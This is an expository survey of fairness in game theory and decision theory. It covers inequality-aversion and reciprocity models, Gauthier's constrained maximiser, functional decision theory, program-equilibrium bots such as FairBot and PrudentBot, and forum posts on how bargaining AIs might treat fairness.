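Ann now does better to cooperate if Bob cooperates and to defect if he defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria whenever both players have a beta of at least 0.4. In material terms the players still face a prisoner's dilemma, but given what they care about, their problem is now whether to trust each other. The change creates a problem of choosing between equilibria here, since selfish players had only mutual defection.

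Fehr and Schmidt mainly wanted to explain why people seem fair in some experiments and ruthless in others. Suppose several proposers each offer one responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder considers only the highest offer. Fehr and Schmidt proved that at least two proposers will offer the entire sum, however much the players dislike earning less or more than others. No proposer can secure an equal split by offering less, because a rival will outbid her and leave her with nothing. She would rather win the deal herself, so she raises her offer, and the others do the same. Alvin Roth and colleagues ran this game in four countries, with nine proposers per responder, and offers reached the predicted level after about five or six rounds.

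A fair agent in a competitive market can behave exactly like a selfish one. Under other rules, a selfish agent can behave like a fair one. In a public good game, each player decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone, and a selfish player puts in nothing. But if players can pay to punish one another afterwards, a single player with a strong enough dislike of inequality can make contributing worthwhile for the rest. In one of Fehr and Schmidt's four-player examples, there is an equilibrium in which all four contribute the maximum if everyone believes that at least one of them has an alpha of 1.5 or more and a beta of 0.6 or more. In the experiment they discuss, roughly 80% of people contributed everything when punishment was possible, and most contributed little when it was not.

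The model does badly in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. It predicts that a dictator will give half if their beta is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. Yet in one experiment that Fehr and Schmidt cite, about 60% of dictators gave something in between. They reply that the formula is deliberately simple, and that these gifts can be explained if each extra dollar people have over the other player bothers them more than the last. This repair seems reasonable, though it gives up some of the simplicity that made the model appealing.

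### Rewarding kindness and punishing unkindness

In Fehr and Schmidt's model, an agent's utility depends on who ends up with what, but not on the motives behind that outcome. Rabin had earlier built a model around motives in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), in which players will give up money to help someone who is being kind to them and to hurt someone who is being unkind.

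To measure how kind Ann is to Bob, Rabin starts with what Ann believes Bob will do. Given that, her options fix a range of payoffs for Bob. Rabin sets aside options that are worse for one of them and no better for the other, and takes the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoffs that remain for Bob. He treats this as Bob's equitable payoff. Ann's kindness is then:

(Bob's payoff − Bob's equitable payoff) / (the most she could give him − the least she could give him)

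The lowest payoff in the denominator takes the wasteful options into account. Kindness is positive if Ann gives Bob more than the equitable payoff and negative if she gives him less. It lies between −1 and ½. If nothing Ann does can affect Bob's payoff, her kindness is zero.

Ann's utility is:

her material payoff + (Bob's kindness to her) × (1 + her kindness to Bob)

In Rabin's model, a player gains utility from being kind to someone she thinks is being kind to her, and from hurting someone she thinks is being unkind. The constant 1 in her utility function doesn't affect her choice. Rabin includes it so that a player who has been treated badly is worse off even after taking revenge.

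Bob's kindness depends on what he expected Ann to do, so Ann's utility depends on what she thinks he expected. In a fairness equilibrium, each player maximises this kind of utility, correctly predicts the other's strategy, and knows that the other has predicted hers.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates this when every material payoff in the original table is multiplied by a number *X*, the size of the stakes, and both players expect mutual cooperation. Bob could take 5*X* and leave Ann with 0, but he cooperates and gives her 3*X*. Her equitable payoff is 1.5*X*, so his kindness is (3*X* − 1.5*X*)/3*X* = ½. By the same calculation, Ann's kindness is ½ if she cooperates and −½ if she defects. Her utility from cooperating is 3*X* + ½ × 1½ = 3*X* + ¾, and her utility from defecting is 5*X* + ½ × ½ = 5*X* + ¼. Cooperating is at least as good for her as defecting if *X* is no more than ¼.

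Now suppose both expect mutual defection. Bob could give Ann 5*X* by cooperating, but he defects and leaves her with *X*. Her equitable payoff is 3*X*, so his kindness is (*X* − 3*X*)/4*X* = −½. If Ann defects in return, her utility is *X* − ½ × ½ = *X* − ¼. If she cooperates, it is 0 − ½ × 1½ = −¾. Defecting gives her more money and lets her hurt someone who is hurting her, so mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes.

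With small stakes there are therefore two fairness equilibria, and the players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Rabin points out that simple altruism couldn't produce both. An altruist who would give up 2*X* to help a cooperator by 3*X* would certainly give up *X* to help a defector by 4*X*, so she would cooperate either way.

Fehr and Schmidt's model can also produce both equilibria, since cooperating with a defector leaves the cooperator with much less than the defector. But no function of material payoffs can account for another of Rabin's examples. Ann and Bob each choose between the opera and a boxing match. Both get nothing if they go to different events. If they go to the same one, the player who prefers it gets 2*X* and the other gets *X*. Ann prefers the opera and Bob the boxing. If Bob goes to the boxing because he expects Ann there, he is doing what suits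 them both, and she does best to join him. If he goes although he expects her at the opera, he is giving up *X* to deny her 2*X*. His kindness is then −1, and when *X* is below 1 she prefers to stay at the opera, denying him 2*X* in return. Bob's action and the material payoffs of Ann's options are the same in both cases, but her best response differs.

Intentions also matter because an action counts as kind only if the player could have done otherwise. If Bob has no choice but to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, his kindness is zero, so Ann owes him nothing and defects. Experiments test this more directly by varying the alternatives available to a proposer.

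In Rabin's model, the effect of fairness fades as material payoffs grow, because kindness is bounded. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's gain from defecting on a cooperator is 2*X*, but her loss from being unkind is always ½.

| Stakes (*X*) | Utility from cooperating with a cooperator | Utility from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 5.25 |

These numbers don't correspond to particular sums of money, since Rabin doesn't say how many dollars one unit is worth. He shows more generally that when the stakes are large enough, an outcome that isn't a Nash equilibrium of the material game isn't a fairness equilibrium either. He finds this plausible, and suggests that most people would refuse 10 cents out of a dollar but accept $1 million out of $10 million.

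In Fehr and Schmidt's model, by contrast, only shares matter. A responder with an alpha of 1 would refuse 3 million dollars out of 10 million, which is hard to believe. The experiments in the first section found that larger sums lowered offers only slightly but made rejections rarer. Concern for fairness probably does fade as the stakes rise, but more slowly than Rabin's examples suggest.

Rabin's model is more realistic, but because utility in it depends on beliefs, it requires an extension of game theory, and it covers only two players who choose at the same time. Fehr and Schmidt object that it goes wrong when players move in turn. In a prisoner's dilemma of that kind, it allows the second player to cooperate even after the first has defected, which people almost never do. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their own formula for simplicity, and argue that someone who wants to punish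 bad intentions will often behave as if she disliked being behind. So the claim that standard game theory still applies is true of their model but only partly true of Rabin's.

### Homo Egualis

Fehr and Schmidt's formula is simple enough to program easily. In 2008 the computer scientists de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, in *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, argued that designers should include such a formula in programs that bargain with people or on their behalf. Designers usually assumed that players were selfish, and their programs could get poor results when people did not behave that way.

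One example is the traveller's dilemma. Two travellers each claim a value for lost luggage, up to 100 dollars. Both receive the lower claim, with 2 dollars added for the traveller who made it and 2 deducted for the other. Each traveller gets more by claiming a dollar less than the other, so selfish travellers would both end up claiming 2 dollars. People usually claim close to 100. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can explain this, because undercutting a claim of 100 by a dollar gains 1 dollar but creates a lead of 4, which anyone with a beta above 0.25 would rather avoid. But by the same reasoning, two claims of 50 are also an equilibrium.

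De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, built learning agents that used the formula, under the name Homo Egualis. In their version of the ultimatum game, the proposer learned by comparing its current demand with a randomly varied one in each round and moving towards whichever gave it more utility. The responder didn't learn, and rejected any offer that gave it negative utility. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, with 10,000 rounds per run.

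With an alpha of 0.6 and a beta of 0.3, the formula implies that the proposer should offer 0.6/2.2, or about 27%. The learners ended up offering 27.7% on average. When the responder could no longer reject offers, the offer fell to zero. With a beta of 0.7, the proposer still offered half even when the responder couldn't reject.

Learning was harder when both agents made demands at the same time and got nothing if the demands added up to more than the total. With the standard learning method, the agents never held on to a valid division. After de Jong and colleagues modified the method to prevent sudden jumps and to lower demands after a failure, the agents settled on about 48% each in every run. The modified method also worked with up to 100 agents, although they had to learn more slowly.

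These results show that simple learners can find the solutions that the formula implies. De Jong and colleagues describe the results as human-like, but they chose the alpha and beta themselves, and 27% is well below the 40% or so that people offer on average. A responder who refuses anything under 40% would need an alpha of 2. The researchers wrote a concern for fairness into the agents' utilities from the start, so the agents did not acquire it from experience.

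### Vanberg's objection

The economist Vanberg (2008), in *On the Economics of Moral Preferences*, objects to treating moral concerns as additional items in the utility function. *How to play the games?* (Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït, 2011) quotes his argument that principles of fairness and justice are codes of conduct. They tell people not to lie or steal and to keep their promises, so they deal less with what a person wants than with "how she seeks to achieve what she wants". On this view, being disposed to follow ethical rules is different from caring about how others fare.

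Suppose Bob promises Ann 6 dollars out of 10 and then gives her 5. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives Ann the same utility as if he had offered her 5 from the start. Someone who thinks that promises bind would regard these as quite different events. Rabin's model does somewhat better, since it takes account of what Bob could have done. But it measures kindness in payoffs, so it counts a lie and an honest choice as equally unkind if Bob had the same alternatives and Ann's payoff is the same.

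Courtois and colleagues take up Vanberg's point and show how one might leave the payoffs alone and change the rule by which players choose. They use an idea from the mathematician Claude Berge, in which each player picks the strategy that is best for the other. In the original prisoner's dilemma, if Ann cooperates, she gets 3 when Bob cooperates and 0 when he defects, and the same is true for Bob. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Berge equilibrium, and mutual defection isn't. But either player could still get 5 by defecting, so only players who follow the rule will keep cooperating. Courtois and colleagues suggest that people follow it in some situations and maximise their own payoffs in others.

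Economists can answer Vanberg by describing outcomes more fully. "Getting 5 dollars after a broken promise" can have a lower utility than "getting 5 dollars", and "breaking a promise" can have a low utility for the person who does it. Isaac (1997), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, defends extended utility functions, though he recognises that a person's moral goals or rules may be inconsistent. Her behaviour might then be inconsistent too, and no utility function would describe it.

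A utility function can also value actions directly. Alger and Weibull (2016) describe people who combine self-interest with a moral concern about what would happen if others acted as they do. Suppose Ann puts a weight of 0.6 on what she would get if Bob copied her and 0.4 on what she actually gets. If Bob cooperates, cooperating gives her 3 and defecting gives her 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. If he defects, cooperating gives her 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and defecting gives her 1. She cooperates whatever he does, much as a rule-follower would, but she is still maximising a utility function.

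These answers show that a maximiser can respect rules of conduct, but they usually imply that Ann would defect if the gain were large enough. Someone who wouldn't risk breaking a promise for any gain, however small the risk, violates the continuity axiom from the previous section, so no ordinary utility function represents her preferences. Economists can reasonably reply that hardly anyone is so strict, and that a large but finite weight on keeping promises describes most people well enough.

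The more serious problem is that the theory predicts less. If an outcome can include everything about how it came about, some utility function will fit almost any conduct, and calling a fair agent a maximiser rules out very little. Fehr and Schmidt's formula made a definite prediction about the dictator game, which turned out to be wrong. An economist who adds a new term for each rule people seem to follow can avoid such failures, but must first find out what the rules are.

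## The view that fair play is a policy a maximiser should adopt

A selfish agent may have reason to play fair even if its utility function gives no weight to fairness. If others can tell how an agent is disposed to act, they will offer better terms to one that keeps its agreements than to one that breaks them whenever it can gain. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. Logicians and computer scientists have since found a version of it for programs that can read each other's code.

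### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes tried to answer a "Foole" who thinks it rational to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him. Gauthier answers the Foole by comparing two kinds of selfish agent. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate in return, as long as the outcome is fair, close to Pareto optimal and better for it than no cooperation. With everyone else, it acts like a straightforward maximiser.

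Gauthier defines a fair outcome by what each party gives up. For each party, there is a gap between the most it could hope to get from a deal and what it would get without one. Its relative concession is the fraction of that gap it gives up. The fair deal makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. If two people divide 10 dollars, value every dollar equally and get nothing without a deal, each could hope for 10, and the fair deal is an even split in which each gives up half. Rescaling an agent's utilities doesn't change these fractions, so the rule doesn't require comparing one agent's utilities with another's.

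Koons (1994) summarises Gauthier's central argument for being a constrained maximiser. People are "translucent", meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly. An agent is therefore more likely to be seen as a constrained maximiser if it is one, and agents seen that way get more chances to cooperate.

Whether this is worth the risk depends on how well agents can judge each other. In Gauthier's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 for defecting on a cooperator, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Agents meet in random pairs, and a share *r* of them are constrained maximisers. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, there is a probability *q* that it misjudges its partner and cooperates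 while the partner defects. In every other case both players defect.

Everyone can count on 1/3 as a starting point. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 whenever it cooperates successfully, which happens with probability *rp*, and loses 1/3 whenever the other player exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Its expected utility is:

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 each time it exploits someone, so its expected utility is:

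1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The constrained maximiser does better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*, or in other words if *rp* is greater than *q* + *rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives Gauthier's condition:

*p*/*q* > 1/*r* + 1

If half the population are constrained maximisers, the right-hand side is 3, so they must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to a straightforward maximiser. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, a constrained maximiser expects 0.43 and a straightforward one 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.4, the constrained maximiser expects 0.40 and the straightforward one does better, with 0.47. The ratio of *p* to *q* must exceed 11 when only a tenth of the population are constrained maximisers, and 2 even when nearly everyone is. Agents who can't tell the two kinds apart have *p* equal to *q*, so they never do better as constrained maximisers.

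The formula takes *r* as given for a single newcomer. With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, the disposition pays only if more than a third of the population already have it. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, "all constrained" and "all straightforward" are therefore both equilibria, and the argument gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved the model by allowing for accidental exploitation but made a similar criticism, that the model applies only to one agent joining a population of simple rule-followers who aren't making rational choices themselves.

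A maximiser also needs a reason to make the disposition a fair one. In the ultimatum game, a visible disposition to refuse offers below 5 dollars works as well as the commitment in the first section, but a visible disposition to refuse offers below 9 would get the responder 9 from a proposer who cares only about money. Gauthier replies that rational agents all have the same opportunity, so none of them can expect another to make a larger relative concession than it would make. That may be right between equals, but it gives an agent no reason to be fair to someone who can't resist.

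### Why not drop the disposition later?

An example from David Hume, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, shows why people doubt that a rational agent would keep to such a policy. Two farmers, Ann and Bob, would each benefit from help with the harvest. Ann's corn is ripe today and Bob's will be ripe tomorrow. Bob would help Ann if he could count on her help in return. But once her corn is in, she gets a payoff of 1 by staying at home and 2/3 by helping him. Bob foresees this and doesn't help, so each of them ends up with 1/3.

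If Ann had a disposition to repay help, and Bob could see it, they would each get 2/3. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, objects that the reasoning that led Ann to acquire the disposition would also lead her to drop it as soon as Bob had finished working. Gauthier replies that an action is rational if it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire. He applied similar reasoning to threats, and held that nuclear retaliation could be rational for a country that had good reason to form the intention to retaliate. MacIntosh points out that after Bob has helped, the rational disposition for Ann to acquire is that of a straightforward maximiser.

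Suppose the disposition is permanent, like a deep habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis. Bob can now rely on Ann, but her help no longer looks like a free and rational choice. Gauthier himself defines rational choice as doing what best satisfies one's present preferences, and tomorrow Ann will prefer to stay at home. MacIntosh describes this as having "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally".

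Alternatively, Ann might give herself a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. If satisfying this preference is worth more to her than the extra 1/3 she could get by defecting, she will help Bob willingly. MacIntosh thinks this is the better reading of Gauthier, but it means that she is maximising a different utility function rather than constraining herself. Fairness would then be one of her preferences, much as in Rabin's model, and her selfish ends would explain only why she acquired it.

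The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different answer, which he called resolute choice, in a 1990 book on decisions over time. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want at each later point and considers only plans it would then be willing to carry out. If Ann is sophisticated, she knows that she won't help Bob tomorrow, so she can't honestly offer to, and she gets 1/3. A resolute agent picks the best plan overall and carries it out because it is the plan, which would get Ann 2/3. McClennen argues that a resolute agent needs no compulsion or new preference to do this, and that being able to do it makes the agent better off by its own standards.

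Resolute choice resembles Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps, because both let past decisions limit present ones. But Thornley's agent never has to take an option it likes less than another still available, whereas a resolute Ann does, at least if we ignore the plan. After Bob has helped her, she could get 1 but settles for 2/3. McClennen has shown that resolute agents do better on average when others can predict them. His critics can accept that and still ask why it gives Ann a reason to help Bob once her own corn is in the barn.

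Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, try to remove the conflict by changing what the agent thinks it is choosing. They argue that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. If Bob can predict Ann accurately, he must in effect be working out the same function. So if Ann would decide tomorrow to stay at home, Bob will have predicted it today and refused to help. She therefore compares 2/3 with 1/3 and helps him, while remaining a maximiser.

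A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrates functional decision theory. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and once she is in town, paying has no good effects for her. Evidential decision theory recommends the action she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. It also recommends not paying, because in town she already knows that she is safe. The driver can predict this, so he leaves followers of either theory in the desert. He rescues a follower of functional decision theory because he correctly predicts that she will pay.

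Causal decision theorists may reply that the driver is rewarding a kind of agent, which doesn't make paying rational for someone already in town. The same disagreement arises over Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would leave the open one. Whatever the closed box holds, taking both yields a thousand dollars more than taking one, yet players who take one usually leave much richer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a prisoner's dilemma against a near-replica has this structure, and notes that both positions still have committed defenders. The next section returns to superrationality, the related idea that such players cooperate because they expect each other to reason alike.

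Even if functional decision theory is correct, it supports fairness only when a prediction depends on the agent's decision. If Bob helped Ann because he is generous, or because he mistook her for someone else, the theory gives a selfish Ann no reason to help him in return.

Whether it is rational to keep to the policy matters less to someone designing an agent, because a program follows the policy it is given. The designer is a maximiser choosing among policies, as Gauthier wanted. The encyclopedia describes work by the philosopher Peter Danielson, who asked which computer programs would do well in a prisoner's dilemma against many others when programs can read and run each other.

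### FairBot and PrudentBot

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs that can read each other's code, where neither player would gain by submitting a different program. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a program that determines whether to cooperate. Two copies of a program that always defects are in equilibrium, just as mutual defection is in the ordinary game, but there are also cooperative equilibria.

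One way to get cooperation is to write a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. With the payoffs from the first section, two copies get 3 each, and anyone who submits a different program against it gets at most 1. But adding an irrelevant comment to one copy makes the two defect on each other, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and compares a world full of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

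A more flexible program might run the other program to see what it does. But if the other program does the same, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this by using proofs. Their FairBot searches for a proof that the other program cooperates with it, then cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs do. As long as those axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

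Vladimir Slepnev showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This isn't obvious, because mutual cooperation, with each cooperating because the other does, and mutual defection both seem consistent. His proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in the 1950s. Löb's theorem is that, for any statement *S*, if the axioms can prove "if *S* is provable, then *S* is true", they can also prove *S*.

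The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "if *L* is provable, then *S* is true."

1. Suppose *L* is provable. Then the axioms prove what *L* asserts, which is that *S* is true if *L* is provable.
2. Any proof can be checked mechanically, so the axioms also prove that *L* is provable. Putting these together, they prove *S*.
3. So if *L* is provable, *S* is provable. We are given that if *S* is provable, it is true. Therefore, if *L* is provable, *S* is true.
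4. But this is exactly what *L* asserts. We have now proved *L* without assuming anything beyond what we were given, so *L* is provable, and *S* follows.

Now let *S* be "both FairBots cooperate". If *S* is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates and so cooperates itself, which makes *S* true. This reasoning needs only the programs' code, and the axioms can prove that if *S* is provable, then *S* is true. By Löb's theorem, *S* is therefore provable, so both FairBots find these proofs and cooperate.

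Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and defects otherwise. If two programs instead cooperated unless they could prove that the other defects, the same argument would show that they both defect, so this seemingly more trusting rule would make them worse off.

FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs from different axioms. An actual program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but a FairBot that checks every proof up to a large enough length will also cooperate with its copy. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* develops a version of Löb's theorem for such limited programs.

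A selfish designer would still object that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could exploit that program without penalty. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against an unconditional cooperator, which would cooperate even with a program that always defects.

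PrudentBot needs an extra axiom for the second test. To show that FairBot defects against an unconditional defector, it has to show that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot assumes that consistency as an axiom. It can then establish that FairBot passes both tests, and that another PrudentBot does too.

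Here is what each program earns against four opponents, using the payoffs from the first section.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, but only by exploiting a program that would never harm it. Barasz and colleagues defend this with the example of a cold virus that "cooperates" with its host by not making him sicker. Nobody thinks the host should repay it by infecting his friends. They add that the case would be different if the virus could predict and respond to its host's behaviour. This seems a good reason not to treat everything as a partner, but a poor defence of exploiting a trusting person. Similarly, Danielson's version of constrained maximisation spares unconditional cooperators, while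 another of his programs, the reciprocal cooperator, exploits them and scores higher. If fair play is only a policy for getting more, it doesn't extend to those who would cooperate anyway.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent, because someone could write an opponent that rewards any feature of another program's code, however arbitrary. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that it can prove would cooperate with a program that always defects. PrudentBot and FairBot both get 1 against TrollBot, while a program that always cooperates gets 3. The researchers think one is unlikely to meet a TrollBot in practice, but they don't have a formal way to rule such opponents out.

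### Simulating the other program

The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld found a way to make simulation work without proofs. His 2019 program cooperates outright with a small probability, epsilon. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and does whatever the other program does in the simulation.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first again, and so on. At each level there is some chance, epsilon, that the program cooperates without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends. The program one level up copies this cooperation, as does each program above it, back to the first. If epsilon is 5%, the chain is about 20 runs long on average.

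An unconditional defector can exploit the program 5% of the time, but it earns only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, and would have got 3 by cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that two of Oesterheld's programs are in equilibrium even if they use different values of epsilon. The note also covers a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the other's, which is close to Gauthier's original idea. Oesterheld's program also cooperates with FairBot, although Oesterheld's runs simulations and FairBot looks for proofs.

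*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that programs of this type in effect play a repeated game within a single round. Each simulation acts like another round, and the chance of continuing is 1 minus epsilon. Cooperating first and then copying the other player is called tit-for-tat.

With three players, the method's computation may never end. Each program has two others to simulate, so each simulation starts 2 − 2 × epsilon new ones on average. If epsilon is 5%, that average is 1.9, and the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. The programs could prevent this by cooperating without simulating anyone at least half the time, but they would then be easy to exploit.

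### When agents can't read each other

All these programs need access to the code that the other side will actually run. Without the other program's code, FairBot can't prove anything about that program, so it always defects. An opponent that can show one program and run another can display FairBot's code, defect, and collect 5. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and answer "no, not yet". They mention that the results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code, and that even the finite versions might need very long computations.

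Gauthier's condition doesn't require perfect information, but his agents must be more than twice as good at recognising each other as straightforward maximisers are at fooling them, and usually much better than that. People who know each other well may meet this standard. Strangers who meet once seem less likely to, particularly if a straightforward maximiser can learn to look trustworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they often have to deliberate in public. Barasz and colleagues also think governments and corporations resemble the programs in their paper more than people do, though they don't think the results carry over in any simple way.

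Two programs can read each other's code perfectly and still disagree about what is fair. In the prisoner's dilemma there is only one sensible way to cooperate, so FairBot only has to check that the other program will do its part. In the ultimatum game there are eleven possible divisions of 10 dollars, and a program needs to know which of them to insist on. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural extensions of FairBot and PrudentBot to other games leave the two sides with a coordination or bargaining problem, and don't help them solve it. If one program insists on half and the other on 6 dollars, both can prove that no deal will happen, and both get nothing.

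## The view that fair play is an aim outside the utility function

Bargainers need some way to decide which division to aim for. *Conceptual problems with utility functions*, a July 2018 post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, argues that a utility function can't provide one. It begins with the ultimatum game. According to the post, it is meaningless to ask how two "perfectly rational" agents would play, because the game has many Pareto optimal outcomes and no clear way to choose between them. Real people choose by their notions of fairness, which are among their values.

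This is puzzling because a utility function is supposed to contain all of an agent's values already. If we add fairness to the payoffs, as Fehr and Schmidt do, the players are in a different game, which may have several equilibria. Ann and Bob's prisoner's dilemma, for example, went from one equilibrium to two when they came to dislike inequality. When there are several, the players have to choose among them, and whatever they use to choose is a value that the new payoffs don't include. The author concludes that human values are more than a ranking of outcomes and are "also a part of the decisionmaking process itself".

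### Objections to the 2018 posts

One reader replied that the ultimatum game is hard because each player's strategy depends on the other's, a difficulty that has nothing to do with utility functions. The reader added that perfectly selfish agents would imitate fairness only to stop others rejecting their offers, and that anyone who wants real fairness can add it to the utility function. The author answered that an agent can "literally just do something", as people do, without basing its strategy on the other's. Calling this irrational seemed silly to the author, because the supposedly rational calculation never reaches an answer.

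The reader also pointed out that some people really are that selfish. The author thought that even two selfish people deal with each other in a world full of human values, which affects how they behave. Another reader noted that agents who follow functional decision theory can sometimes reach better outcomes without valuing fairness for its own sake. The author questioned whether one agent can do better than another when they value different things, but accepted that the comparison might make sense if their values were nearly the same.

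Later that month, the author tried again to explain the idea, distinguishing wanting everyone to get something from wanting not to be exploited. An agent that wants not to be exploited might give up part of the total so that a partner with a self-serving idea of fairness gains nothing from that idea. The author doubted that there is a principled way to put one of these concerns in the utility function and the other in the decision theory, the procedure that turns utilities and beliefs into choices. Part of the difficulty is that exploitation is about how much the other side takes, whatever its utility function, so the agent needs a concept of resources as well as utilities.

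A reader of the second post replied that only some AI researchers expect the right way to deal with others to follow from individual maximising. Ordinary game theory treats games with several players as a separate subject, and the post seemed consistent with this. The author conceded that this might be right. The concession greatly weakens the case against utility functions, because game theorists can keep them and say that players also need a way to choose between equilibria. The remaining claim is that this way of choosing expresses a value and isn't just a convention, like driving on the left. The posts don't specify which value an agent should use, so they don't give it a rule to follow.

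Fairness also has to override an agent's preferences in some situations but not in others. Before an ultimatum game starts, a responder who cares only about money can use fairness to decide whether to plan on refusing offers under 4 dollars or under 5, without going against her preferences. But once the proposer has offered her 1 dollar, refusing it goes against her preferences, unless, like the responder discussed earlier, she can't rank a small, insulting offer against nothing. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so an aim that makes people cooperate there has to override their payoffs. The 2018 posts mostly argue that fairness settles what preferences leave open, whereas most of the older theories need fairness to override preferences.

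### Denying both sides an unfair deal

A later post on the forum turned the idea into a procedure for an AI that bargains with other AIs. The AI ignores the strategic details of the game and asks whether both sides would benefit about equally. If the other agent gains from the situation while taking an unfairly large share and leaving the AI an unfairly small one, the AI stops the deal if it can, and both sides get nothing.

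Suppose the other side has irrevocably committed itself to keeping 9 dollars out of 10. A maximiser that cares only about money takes the remaining dollar. The fair AI refuses it, which the post acknowledges is irrational by the usual standard. But if AIs refused such offers, nobody would gain by building an AI that is better at making these commitments, so designers could stop competing to build one. This benefit depends on the other designers knowing about the policy in time. Against an opponent that committed itself without knowing, the fair AI loses a dollar.

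The procedure gives no answer when the two sides have incompatible ideas of fairness. In the author's example, one player thinks taller people should get more food and the other thinks heavier people should. If the first is taller and the second heavier, they fight. The author therefore thinks the important questions are how agents acquire their notions of fairness and how to make those notions compatible. Even "equal benefit" needs a common scale, which the two agents' utility functions don't provide.

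The procedure also applies only when someone else is treating the agent unfairly. The author was unsure about cases where Alice alone decides and Bob has no power to punish her. Fairness still seems to matter there, which suggests that it belongs in the utility function. But an AI with such a utility function would have to go out of its way to benefit random aliens, and the author wasn't sure that we want that. Commenters on the post mention two reasons to commit to fairness anyway: an agent may not know which side of the game it will play, and onlookers may punish it for being unfair. Neither gives the AI a reason to be fair to an alien if the alien can't retaliate and nobody is watching.

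### Sen's commitment

The economist Amartya Sen argued in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools" that some conduct doesn't fit the standard picture of rational choice. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that his argument depends on separating narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of the difference between sympathy and commitment. If knowing that people are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If you feel no worse off, but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Sen says that commitment "drives a wedge" between what people choose and what is good for them.

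That alone is no problem for utility theory, because a utility function can give weight to ending torture whether or not the agent will feel better. Sen's stronger claim is about goals. In later work he separated three assumptions that economists often make together. "Self-centred welfare" means that a person's welfare depends only on her own situation. "Self-welfare goal" means that her only goal is her own welfare. "Self-goal choice" means that she always chooses what best serves her own goals, whatever they are. According to *Commitment, Identity, and Collective Intentionality*, sympathy conflicts only with self-centred welfare. Commitment need not conflict with self-centred welfare, but it does conflict with the other two, because a committed person will follow a social rule she regards as inviolable even when breaking it would better serve her own welfare and goals.

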